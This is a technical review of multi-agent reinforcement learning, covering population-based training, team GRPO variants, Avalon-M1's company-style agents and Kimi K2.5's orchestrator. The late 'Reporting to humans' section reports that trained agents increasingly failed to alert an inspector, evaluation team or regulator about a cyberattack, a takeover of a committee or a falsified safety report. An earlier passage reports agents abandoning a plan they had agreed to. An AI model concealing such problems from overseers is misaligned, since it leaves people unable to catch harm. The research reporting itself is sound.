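$$P(j \mid i) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(w_{ij} - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that $i$ beats $j$. An evenly matched agent was about seven times as likely to join the game as one that $i$ would beat 83% of the time. The algorithm then divided the four agents into teams at random, so a teammate in one game could be an opponent in the next, and an agent could not rely on habits that worked with only one partner.

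A win or loss comes only after 4,500 decisions, which makes it hard to learn from. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward $R_i(e)$ for 13 kinds of event $e$, such as picking up a flag, being tagged, or a teammate's capture. Reinforcement learning and selection had different objectives:

$$\text{learning: } \max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(e_t)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{selection: } \max_{R_i}\; P(\text{agent } i\text{'s team wins})$$

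The algorithm periodically estimated whether a team of copies of one agent would beat a team of copies of another. If the difference was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, internal rewards and settings. The algorithm then gave each copied value a 5% chance of changing by 20%. The estimate treated a team's skill as the sum of its members' skills, so it could not account for two agents that played especially well together.

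The agents' internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag was high early in training but later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. Agents often followed their teammates midway through training but later mostly stopped, and they defended their own base more toward the end.

Training took about 450,000 games per agent, with 1,920 processes running games in parallel.

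### Which part of the training helped?

Agents that trained against copies of themselves learned nothing when their rewards depended only on wins and losses. With the game's standard points as rewards, they improved but leveled off below strong human players.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested pairs of identical agents on a version of the game without opponents, where they only had to fetch flags on unfamiliar maps. The table shows the average number of flags per match. The last row adds a network that processes information on both a fast and a slow time scale.

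| Training | Flags |
|---|---|
| Self-play, standard points | 9 |
| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, two time scales | 37 |

The population and evolved rewards both helped, but the new network gave the largest gain. The step from 9 to 14 combines varied partners, copying and better settings, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. An agent can also fetch flags alone, so better navigation would raise the score without better teamwork. However, Jaderberg and colleagues report that only the agents with the new network learned a particular way of coordinating their movements through the maze.

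### Results against humans

Forty people who had experience with first-person games played in tournaments with and against the agents, without knowing which type of agent they had. On average, teams of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Two humans never beat two agents, while a human paired with an agent had a 5% chance of doing so. This suggests that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners to some extent, though it doesn't show how much the human contributed.

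Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, won only 25% of their games against the agents after twelve hours of practice. But on one fixed map, they learned to win consistently after six hours by studying the agents' preferred routes and avoiding those routes.

The agents' advantage came partly from speed and accuracy. They reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tagging attempts succeeded, compared with 48%. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did against scripted opponents, but their margins in flags captured were similar.

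### Simulated soccer

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained 32 independent learners with simple round bodies to play two-against-two soccer. The algorithm drew all four players in each match at random from the population. It rewarded agents for scoring, running toward the ball and moving the ball toward the opponents' goal, and penalized them for conceding. PBT adjusted the weight of each reward and how far ahead the agent looked for it.

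None of these rewards directly favors passing, and the reward for running toward the ball discourages it. At first both teammates chased the ball. Then selection reduced the weight on that reward, the players spread out, and passes of more than ten meters became more common. In an ablation without these extra rewards, agents improved quickly once copying and perturbation began.

To test for passing, Liu and colleagues gave one player the ball, put two opponents in front of it, and placed its teammate on the left or right. In 100 episodes of each arrangement, an early version of an agent made 0 passes with the teammate on the left and 31 with the teammate on the right, and its opponents intercepted the ball 100 and 90 times. A later version made 76 and 56 passes, with 24 and 27 interceptions. The agents had no centralized critic, so independent learners can acquire teamwork this way. But running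 and kicking help a team even before anyone learns to pass, whereas a lone press in the button game doesn't help.

The soccer results also show why it is hard to choose a score for selection. In a tournament among teams from earlier training runs, team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against team B, B won or drew 71.1% against team C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. A single rating placed B first and wrongly predicted that B would usually beat A. Selection on such a rating can spread a strategy just because it suits the current opponents.

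*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) replaced the round bodies with humanoids that have 56 controllable joint movements. The agents first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practiced drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played matches in populations of 16. To select agents, the researchers scored each one against a mixture of population members chosen to be hard to exploit. Unlike in the earlier study, teammates were two copies of the same agent, so they shared all their weights.

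Teamwork again developed late in training. During the first 24 hours, the players got better at controlling the ball but crowded around it. By the end, when at least one teammate was close to the ball, exactly one was close more than 85% of the time. About 6% of touches were passes, and around 40% of those traveled more than ten meters. Three separate populations support these results, but each took six weeks to train, with 4,096 processors simulating matches and 128 servers running the agents' networks.

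### Competition without a population

Teams can also develop this kind of coordination without PBT. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments (Baker et al., 2020), hiders earned a reward if all of them were out of sight and a penalty if the seekers could see any of them. The agents trained through self-play, and the hiders learned to build shelters together from movable boxes. As the seekers found ways in, the hiders had to find new defenses.

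All the agents shared one set of weights, and a centralized critic saw the full state during training. Both may have helped, but the agents didn't need a population to copy from. Competition kept changing the task, so a successful strategy could stop working. The standard button game has no opponents to push a waiting team away from its equilibrium.

### Populations of opponents

Researchers also use populations to keep agents from learning to beat only one opponent. Policy-space response oracles, a 2017 method, maintains a set of policies and estimates how well each does against the others. It then finds a mixture of these policies that is hard to exploit, trains a new policy against that mixture, and adds the new policy to the set. The earlier soccer study notes that this approach relies on past policies, while PBT trains agents alongside one another, which uses data more efficiently and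 is easier to run in parallel.

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar league trained agents to play full games of StarCraft II against earlier versions of themselves and against opponents trained to find their weaknesses. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, which is strong evidence that training against varied opponents helps. It is weak evidence about coordination between separate agents, because one policy controlled all of a player's units.

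A similar population can provide opponents for a team whose members act separately. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) uses MAPPO to train attackers against a pool of frozen defenders. Once the attackers do well enough, the algorithm adds their current policy to the attacker pool and trains the defenders. The pool only provides opponents, so teamwork still has to come from training with MAPPO.

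### Populations of partners

Agents trained together often develop habits that a new partner doesn't know. Fictitious co-play (Strouse et al., 2021) first trains several agents separately in self-play and saves copies of each from different stages of training. It then trains a new agent with all of these copies as frozen partners. In a cooperative cooking game, this improved play with unfamiliar partners, including people.

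Learning to work with strangers is different from discovering a joint strategy. Suppose 20% of the frozen partners in the two-agent button game always press and the rest always wait. A new agent that can't tell them apart averages −2 by pressing and −0.2 by waiting, so it learns to wait. If it could see its partner's choice first, it would copy that choice and average 2.8. But if no partner ever pressed, the new agent would have no reason to press.

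Language models can supply partners that no training run has produced. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe different ways of behaving in a task and turn each description into a program. An agent then trains with these programs as partners. In four cooperative environments, agents trained this way did better with unfamiliar partners than agents from population-based baselines. Larger populations were more varied and improved the agents' worst results. In the button game, one program could be a partner that always presses, even if every learned agent waits.

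### Populations of language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied PBT to a language model with four billion parameters in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight copies of the model on logic puzzles and compared them with eight independent runs. They also tested copying without perturbation. The table gives average test accuracy in percent over the last fifth of training.

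| Method | Well-tuned initial settings | Poor initial settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4 | 40.9 |
| Copying only | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| Copying and perturbing | 77.6 | 76.4 |

With poor settings, copying accounted for most of the improvement, and perturbation added another six points. Perturbation made no clear difference with good settings. The best independent run with those settings scored 78.0%, and the best member of the full population scored 78.1%, so PBT mainly raised the scores of the weaker runs. The eight learners in each condition used 2,112 GPU-hours in total.

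Better settings explained only part of the population's advantage. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues combined the population's final settings and used them for eight new independent runs, which did better than the original independent runs but worse than the population. However, each model worked on its own tasks without interacting with the others, so these results concern the reliability of training, not coordination.

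In *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), the models interact, but as rivals. Four teachers write programming problems, and four students try to solve them. A teacher earns $1 - \rho$ for a valid problem, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the student's attempts that solve it, but earns nothing if every attempt fails. All eight share a frozen model with seven billion parameters, and each trains its own small set of additional weights. Every ten updates, the algorithm replaces the weakest quarter of the teachers and of the students with altered or combined copies of stronger ones.

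A single model that wrote and solved its own problems soon settled on ones it could reliably solve, while the problems in the population kept getting harder. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, the population's members averaged 27.0% and the single model scored 17.3%. On two easier programming benchmarks, the differences were less than two points. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave the single model as much computation as each member, so the whole population used several times as much.

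*Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) argues that populations may be essential for large models to learn specialized roles and work with varied partners. It also concedes that, for a fixed budget, training one large model is often more efficient than training many smaller ones.

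## Do these mechanisms work for teams of language models?

The language models in Xu and colleagues' population never worked together, and those in PopuLoRA were rivals. Developers have begun to train language models as teams that earn a joint reward. Unlike the agents in StarCraft, the members of these teams start from a pretrained model and communicate in text.

A language model has already been trained on text about project managers, code review and splitting up a job, whereas a StarCraft agent starts with random weights and has to discover focused fire by accident. In the button game, a developer can write in the prompt that everyone should press. If each of five agents follows this instruction 90% of the time, all five press in 59% of attempts. Each agent's 90% pressing rate is also far above the 44% threshold, so ordinary learning raises that rate towards 100%. A prompt can therefore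 change the starting policy, which decided the outcome in the earlier examples. But someone has to know which joint strategy to ask for, or the model has to work it out from the task description.

Language models that communicate in text also don't need to invent a code. MADDPG's speaker and listener had to learn what each message meant. A language model can propose a plan in a sentence that its teammates already understand, although they may still ignore it.

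### Comparing attempts instead of training a critic

Many developers train language models without a critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes $N$ attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares their rewards $R^i$:

$$A^i = \frac{R^i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R^j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (R^j - \mu)^2$$

The result $A^i$ is the group-relative advantage, which replaces the critic's advantage in a clipped PPO update. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the successes have an advantage of 1.73 and the failures have −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

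In the simplest team version, all agents' outputs in attempt $i$ get the same $A^i$. An agent that wrote something useless in a successful attempt gets 1.73 like its teammates, so credit assignment is as hard as with any other team reward.

Subtracting the group's mean doesn't help agents in the button game, because it changes only the size of the expected gradient, not its direction. Dividing by the spread can make things worse. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts end with everyone waiting and one with everyone pressing. The joint press then has an advantage of 3.87 whether it earned 10 or 1,000, so a developer can't make it count for more by raising the reward. And if five agents each press 5% of the time, only about one group of 16 in 200,000 contains a joint press.

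### Making the comparison at each turn

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, point out that a group comparison is fair only if all the attempts respond to the same prompt. When one agent writes code and another writes tests for it, the prompts in the second round contain whatever the two wrote in the first, which differs between attempts. Their method, AT-GRPO, therefore compares outputs separately for each agent and turn:

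1. The agent writes four candidate outputs in the same situation.
2. The algorithm scores them and computes each one's advantage over the other candidates.
3. The team continues with the best-scoring candidate, and the next agent responds to it.

The score adds a team reward to a reward for how well the agent does its own part, such as whether a tester's tests accept a correct program. This resembles COMA's counterfactual baseline, but uses sampled scores instead of a critic.

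Because the team continues with the best candidate, an agent in training responds to its partner's better outputs. This should weaken relative overgeneralization, which comes from averaging over a partner's mistakes. However, Zhao and colleagues justify this choice by assuming that a candidate with a higher immediate score never leads to a worse final result. That assumption fails in tasks like the button game, where agents score badly for pressing until everyone does it.

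They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters in teams of two. For coding, one agent wrote the program and the other wrote the tests. For math, one reasoned in words and the other wrote Python. In the planning task and the games, one wrote a program to find a solution, and the other checked its output and chose the moves. The table gives accuracy in percent for the larger model. Sokoban is a puzzle in which boxes must be pushed onto targets, in Plan-Path the agents find a route through a grid, and AIME is a math competition.

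| Method | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 9 | 12 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 14 | 47 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| Team, untrained | 16 | 71 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 36.6 |
| Team, GRPO | 30 | 96 | 24.2 | 10.3 | 33.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 96 | 93 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 50.0 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 98 | 96 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 57.0 |

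Giving two copies of the model different instructions produced much of the improvement on Plan-Path before any training. Training with plain GRPO made the team worse at coding, which fits the argument about unfair comparisons. AT-GRPO's clearest success is on Sokoban. Before training, the agent that chose the moves received a correct path for the box from its partner, but followed that path itself and walked into a wall. After training, it had learned to work out its own moves from the box's path, so it went behind the box first and then pushed.

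The comparison with a single agent is not entirely fair. On the planning task and the games, the single agent chose its moves directly, while the team had a member that wrote search programs. The gap between 47% and 96% on Plan-Path may therefore be due more to programming than to teamwork. In math, too, only the team could run code. The team also used more computation. One round of training on coding took about 10 minutes, compared with 5 for the single agent.

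A larger team was not clearly better. A seven-agent team of reasoners, programmers and a judge, trained with AT-GRPO, scored 47.7% on AIME 2024, below both two-agent teams in the table. Whether shared or separate weights worked better depended on the task, as it did in StarCraft and football. For the smaller model, separate weights scored about 2.4 points higher on average across three coding benchmarks, but 4.4 points lower on a set of olympiad problems.

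### Training together or apart

Zhao and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of joint training. Using the smaller model on Plan-Path, they trained the two agents separately and then combined them.

| Training on Plan-Path | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 5% |
| One role trained alone | 11% |
| The other role trained alone | 14.5% |
| Both trained alone, then combined | 16% |
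| Both trained together | 96% |
| Both trained together, then swapped | 6% |

The agents evidently learned to work with each other and not just to do their own jobs. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because an agent trained alone never saw a partner's output and so couldn't practice using it. Zhao and colleagues also don't show that the two kinds of training used equal computation. They estimate that a training step for a team can take up to n × k times as much computation as a step for a single agent, where n is the number of agents and k is the number of turns.

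MAPoRL (Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a multi-agent form of PPO to train models that debate a problem, with a learned verifier scoring their answers. All the debaters have the same role and share weights. Zhao and colleagues compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The small model Phi-3-mini scored 65% alone and 81% with MAPoRL, while Zhao and colleagues' own team of a reasoner and a programmer scored 84.4% without training and 88.7% with it. An untrained team with useful roles thus outscored trained debaters that all had the same role, at least on easy arithmetic where running code helps.

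### Giving each agent its own baseline

Language-model agents don't all act equally often. In a team that answers questions, a verifier may call a search agent only when it needs more evidence. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, showed that a baseline shared by the whole team can then cause very large updates for some agents. Their remedy uses the mean $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ of the rewards from only those steps at which agent $k$ acted:

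$$A^{i,k} = \frac{R^i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose six of eight attempts at a question are correct, but only one of the two in which the search agent acted. With the team's baseline, the search agent's success has an advantage of 0.58 and its failure has −1.73. With its own baseline, they have 1 and −1. Feng and colleagues proved that the team's baseline multiplies an agent's expected squared gradient by roughly

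$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

which is 1.67 in this example. The factor can be much larger when an agent's rewards differ more from the team's, and a few oversized updates can undo what the agents have learned.

The experiments tested the method with Qwen models on math, where a verifier could send a solution back for another round, and on questions that require searching. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts per question and then over six math or seven search benchmarks.

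| Training | Math, 4B | Math, 8B | Search, 3B | Search, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 55.9 | 56.6 | 32.5 | 42.1 |
| Team, shared weights, GRPO | 56.8 | 57.8 | 34.8 | 41.5 |
| Team, shared weights, Dr. MAS | 59.0 | 62.3 | 36.7 | 42.5 |
| Team, separate weights, GRPO | 57.5 | 58.1 | 34.5 | 28.0 |
| Team, separate weights, Dr. MAS | 61.1 | 60.7 | 36.9 | 43.8 |

The 28.0% figure comes from a team that had learned to stop calling its search agent, a behavior that Dr. MAS prevented. This behavior resembles the lazy agent problem that Sunehag and colleagues found with a central controller.

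That one failure also accounts for most of the reported benefit on search. Feng and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of 5.6% on math and 15.2% on search, or 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Without the team that stopped searching, the gain on search is 1.8 points. The 7B search team scored 0.4 points higher than a single agent trained with GRPO when its agents shared weights, and 1.7 points higher when they had separate weights.

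None of these tasks needs joint action in the sense of the button game. One model could write the program and read its output, or solve the problem and check the solution. The teams divide the labor, and an agent that does its part well usually brings the team closer to the reward even if its partner still performs badly. The teams' success is therefore good evidence that training can teach agents complementary roles, but it doesn't show that these methods would escape a bad equilibrium.

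### Avalon-M1: one reward for an organization

A much larger experiment followed in late 2026, when *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as a small company. The model has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active at a time. It starts as a CEO that reads the task, decides how many specialists to hire, up to eight, and writes a role description for each. The agents post on a message board, send direct messages and share files, and each can read everything its teammates have read or written.

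Every agent uses the same weights, so the role description distinguishes the agents, as the label did in earlier systems with parameter sharing. The description carries more information than those labels because a pretrained model already associates "test engineer" with certain behavior.

The reward for an attempt is the sum of its agents' rewards, with no discount for later ones. The algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same task and gives every token the agents wrote in an attempt the same advantage, without estimating each agent's contribution. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that this signal is noisy, since one number may cover millions of tokens, and they doubt that it would suffice for hundreds of agents. Others have been more cautious. Kimi's developers trained only the orchestrator and froze its subagents, and DeepSeek's added a bonus for collaboration.

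A collective reward alone gives the CEO little reason to hire anyone, because a single agent earns the same reward if it reaches the same result more slowly. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt at a deadline, which rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end. They favored tasks with partial credit, such as rebuilding a program and passing as many tests as possible, so that a team working in parallel could earn more before time ran out.

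They also penalized attempts that hired fewer specialists than the budget allowed. This works like a bonus for pressing the button, so the model didn't discover the use of teams by itself. In some environments where acting could lose money, they discouraged inaction by leaving attempts that earned nothing out of the training data. The same rule would help a button team that had settled on a safe reward of zero, because training would no longer reinforce waiting.

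### What the organization gained

The model first learned from 38,374 examples written by another model, then trained with reinforcement learning for 200 steps on 147 environments. Its average score across solo and team attempts on 16 benchmarks it had not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. At the end of training, an organization with up to eight hires beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

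An organization also writes many more tokens than a single agent. Zarov and colleagues therefore made a single agent keep working until it had written as many as the organization. They also had eight agents work separately and another copy of the model choose the best answer. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Eight hires | One agent, more thinking | Eight separate agents |
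|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Finding facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |

Letting the single agent think longer recovered about four fifths of the organization's gain on the 11 benchmarks where the organization beat it and this test was run, so most of the improvement came from the extra computation. Eight separate agents also came within a point of the organization on average across 14 benchmarks. The organization led most clearly on the professional tasks, where each agent could do a different part of the work.

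Its main advantage was speed. It reached similar scores about three times as fast as one agent that thought for longer, and nearly twice as fast as eight separate agents. A math proof took 48 minutes on average, compared with 132 for the single agent. These times come from a formula that assumes fixed processing speeds and adds up the longest chain of steps that had to run in order, so they don't depend on how busy the computers were.

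Organizations with eight hires did worse on both coding benchmarks. Scores fell by almost seven points on Terminal-Bench and from 27.5% to 23.5% on SWE-Bench Pro. With two hires, the SWE-Bench Pro score rose to 35.3%. The SWE-Bench Pro differences are uncertain because the test had only 51 tasks, each attempted once, so the four-point drop amounts to two tasks.

Still, the pattern fits the theory in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, in which teams have an advantage only if a task splits into independent parts. Sections of a research report can be written separately, but a change to one part of a program can break another. However, the theory is about how much training data is needed, while these scores measure a model that has finished training.

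A direct test of the theory would train a single agent on the same environments with the same computation, but Zarov and colleagues lacked the resources to do this. As the closest comparison, they placed two other models in the same organization: Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same base model as Avalon, and Inkling Small. Each scored lower there than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Averaged over all 16, Nemotron scored 2.7 points lower and Inkling 5.2 points lower. This suggests that Avalon's training taught it to use a team, though the other models may have done worse only because they were unfamiliar with the tools.

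### Roles that formed during training

The CEO and its power to hire were part of the design, but the team structure beneath the CEO changed as the model learned. In 15 environments where teams built software, "lead" roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Other specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as they read one another's. The lead made about twice as many calls as other specialists to the tools that produced the software, and only 6.5% of its calls were for coordination, compared with 31% of theirs.

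The teams' opening plans changed in the same direction. Early in training, 71% of plans gave each agent a component to build, and by the end 36% did. The share of plans in which one agent owned the code while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. The share of organizations with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%.

These changes show that agents with the same weights and reward can develop different roles even if the algorithm never estimates their individual contributions. Hide-and-seek agents did the same in a simpler world. But the roles may have come from pretraining text about human companies, and reinforcement learning may only have made some of them more common. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim that the hierarchy itself improved the scores.

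With one specialist, the agents spent 12% of their working time coordinating through messages, shared documents and other organizational work, and with eight they spent 30%. On long tasks, attempts with very little or very much coordination tended to score below average.

### A game that needs joint action

Zarov and colleagues also tested checkpoints of the model on games it had not trained on. One of these games, the stag hunt, resembles the button game. Eight agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare guarantees four tokens, while the stag is worth more but is caught only if at least six agents choose it.

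Early in training, 98% of agents chose the stag, and groups succeeded in 2.97 of three rounds on average. By the end, only 56% chose it, and groups succeeded in 1.47 rounds. Training on a collective reward made the model worse at the only kind of task in these experiments that strictly requires joint action. Agents wrote more often about the safety of the guaranteed reward and the risk that others would not join in, which is the same reasoning that leads a button team to wait. Their reasoning did not become more openly selfish.

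If each agent had chosen the stag independently 56% of the time, groups would have succeeded in about 24% of rounds, but they succeeded in 49%. Some groups probably settled on the stag and others on the hare, as teams do on either side of the threshold in the button game.

Agents also contributed less in a public goods game, where everyone gains if everyone contributes but each agent does better by keeping its share. Halfway through training, agents contributed an average of 81% of what they had, and by the end they contributed about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

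Another scenario showed that agents can agree to a plan and then not follow it. A crew was running out of air, and two of its eight members had to leave for the others to survive. At every checkpoint before the final one, enough agents left in time in every run. At the final checkpoint, in two of 30 runs, the crew drew lots but most of those chosen refused to go, and the air ran out. One of them stayed even though it had written that it was happy to leave if the group thought it should.

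It isn't clear what caused these declines. The training tasks rarely required an agent to take a risk that succeeded only if others took it too, so training may not have rewarded keeping the habit. Zarov and colleagues also had no comparable model trained to work alone, so they can't tell whether the collective reward caused the declines or whether any long training run would have had the same effect.

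### Reporting to humans

Three further scenarios tested whether agents would take part in something harmful and whether they would tell anyone about it. In the first, the group could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, which was based on the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, other agents urged the tested agents to join a cyberattack that would help them pass an evaluation.

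No agent took control from the committee in 300 runs, none joined the attack, and at every checkpoint at least 99% of engineers refused to sign. But the agents reported the problem to humans less often as training went on. The table shows percentages of engineers for the safety report and percentages of runs for everything else.

| Scenario | Who could receive a report | Step 50 | Lowest point | Step 200 |
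|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Independent inspector | 100 | 7 or less | 7 or less |
| Cyberattack | Evaluation team | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Falsified safety report | Regulator | 68 | 36 | 53 |

Reporting of the falsified document recovered to 68% by step 190 before falling again, so the decline lasted in only two of the three scenarios. With 30 runs per checkpoint, the falls in those two are far too large to be due to chance. Near the end of the cyberattack test, Zarov and colleagues had to use a different version of the model to play the agents urging the attack, but reporting had almost disappeared before then.

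Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the organization. Their experiments don't isolate this cause, and earlier research found that single agents also report less when tasks are more complex or offer other ways to respond. For most of training, the agents still considered reporting but decided against it. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, but in only 70% at step 200.

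## Which of these mechanisms do frontier developers use?

Zarov and colleagues described nearly every step of Avalon-M1's training, but they don't consider it a frontier model. Companies with stronger models have published less about how they train agents to work together. The most detailed account from these companies is Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which describes an orchestrator that learns to delegate to subagents whose weights never change. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that OpenAI trains some of its agents in teams, but gives few details.

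In the table below, "absent" means that the developer's own description rules a mechanism out. "Undisclosed" means that the main text of the source doesn't settle whether the developer uses it. One entry in the DeepSeek row is based on a second-hand description, and the others in that row are unconfirmed. The table doesn't cover Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta.

| Developer | Team reward | Joint weight updates | Shared weights | Centralized critic | Value factorization | Joint exploration | Population | Communication in training | Communication in deployment | Source |
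|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2.5) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disclosed | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | *Kimi K2.5* |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek (V4.1-Flash) | Second-hand | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Zarov and colleagues |

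The reward for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 measures the result of the whole team, but only the orchestrator learns from it, so it isn't a team reward in the usual sense. The learning objective contains no value function, so it uses neither a centralized critic nor value factorization. Moonshot's entry under joint exploration refers to a bonus for delegating.

### Kimi trains only the orchestrator

Moonshot calls its method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. The orchestrator is the model in training, and it has tools for creating subagents and giving them tasks. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints saved earlier in training. An attempt goes as follows:

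1. The orchestrator reads the task. It either uses a tool itself or creates a group of subagents, each with its own part of the task.
2. The subagents work at the same time and return their results.
3. The orchestrator reads the results and decides what to do next.
4. When the attempt ends, the algorithm scores it and updates the orchestrator's weights. It leaves the subagents' steps out of the update.

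The Kimi team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. First, credit assignment is difficult, because the final answer can be correct despite a subagent's mistake or wrong even though some subagents succeeded. Second, training all the agents together can be unstable. With frozen subagents, the algorithm can treat their answers as observations, much like web search results.

This turns a multi-agent learning problem into a single-agent one. The orchestrator's partners change only when the developer replaces them, so there is little nonstationarity. (The Kimi team replaces them once, starting with small subagents to save computation and switching to larger ones later.) The orchestrator also chooses one plan for everyone, as a central controller would. But it doesn't have to compare every joint action, because it gives instructions in words and each subagent works out its own steps.

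The drawback is that the subagents can't learn to be better partners. Suppose the orchestrator presses one of five buttons itself and can tell four frozen subagents to press theirs. If each subagent follows the instruction with probability $q$, a joint press earns on average

$$15q^4 - 5$$

while leaving everyone to wait earns 1. Giving the instruction is worthwhile only if $q$ is above 80%. If the subagents comply 95% of the time, it earns 7.22, but if they comply 70% of the time, it earns −1.40 and the orchestrator learns not to give it. Training the subagents as well could solve this problem, because a pressing rate of 70% is far above the 44% threshold for a team of five. The orchestrator would have to keep giving the instruction while they learned.

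### A bonus for delegating

An orchestrator that can delegate may still learn to do everything itself. The Kimi team calls this serial collapse and considers it a local optimum. Delegation helps only if the orchestrator divides the task sensibly and combines the results well, and an untrained orchestrator may do neither. Working alone then earns more reward on average, so training reinforces it, much as it reinforces waiting in the button game.

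To counter this, PARL adds two terms to the reward for an attempt $y$ at task $x$:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The first term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. On its own, this would encourage what the Kimi team calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. The middle term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the attempt solved the task.

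An orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by creating fifty subagents and giving each a trivial task that it would complete. Only the task reward gives the orchestrator a reason to assign useful work. This may be why the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, so that the orchestrator eventually optimizes only the task reward.

The button game shows why a temporary bonus can have a lasting effect. When five agents press 5% of the time, pressing is the better action only if the bonus for it exceeds 4.9. The bonus must exceed 2.4 when they press 20% of the time and 0.4 at 40%, and above 44% they need no bonus. The developer can therefore phase out the bonus and the agents will still press together, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than they learn.

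The Kimi team reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose gradually during training. This fits the explanation, but without the schedule for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, it is hard to tell how much of the parallel work was due to the bonus.

### Comparing attempts without a critic

Kimi K2.5 learns by comparing $K$ attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt $j$ is its reward minus the group's average:

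$$A_j = r(x,y_j) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x,y_k)$$

Unlike GRPO, Kimi's rule doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. In a group where 15 attempts end with everyone waiting and one with everyone pressing, the joint press has an advantage of 8.4 if it earns 10 and about 937 if it earns 1,000. Under GRPO, the advantage is 3.87 in both cases. A developer who uses Kimi's rule can therefore make a rare success count for more by raising its reward.

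However, if the model works alone in every attempt in a group, no attempt earns the delegation bonus, so comparing the attempts doesn't encourage delegation. The Kimi team made delegation more likely by choosing tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources, analyzing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts didn't tell the model to work in parallel.

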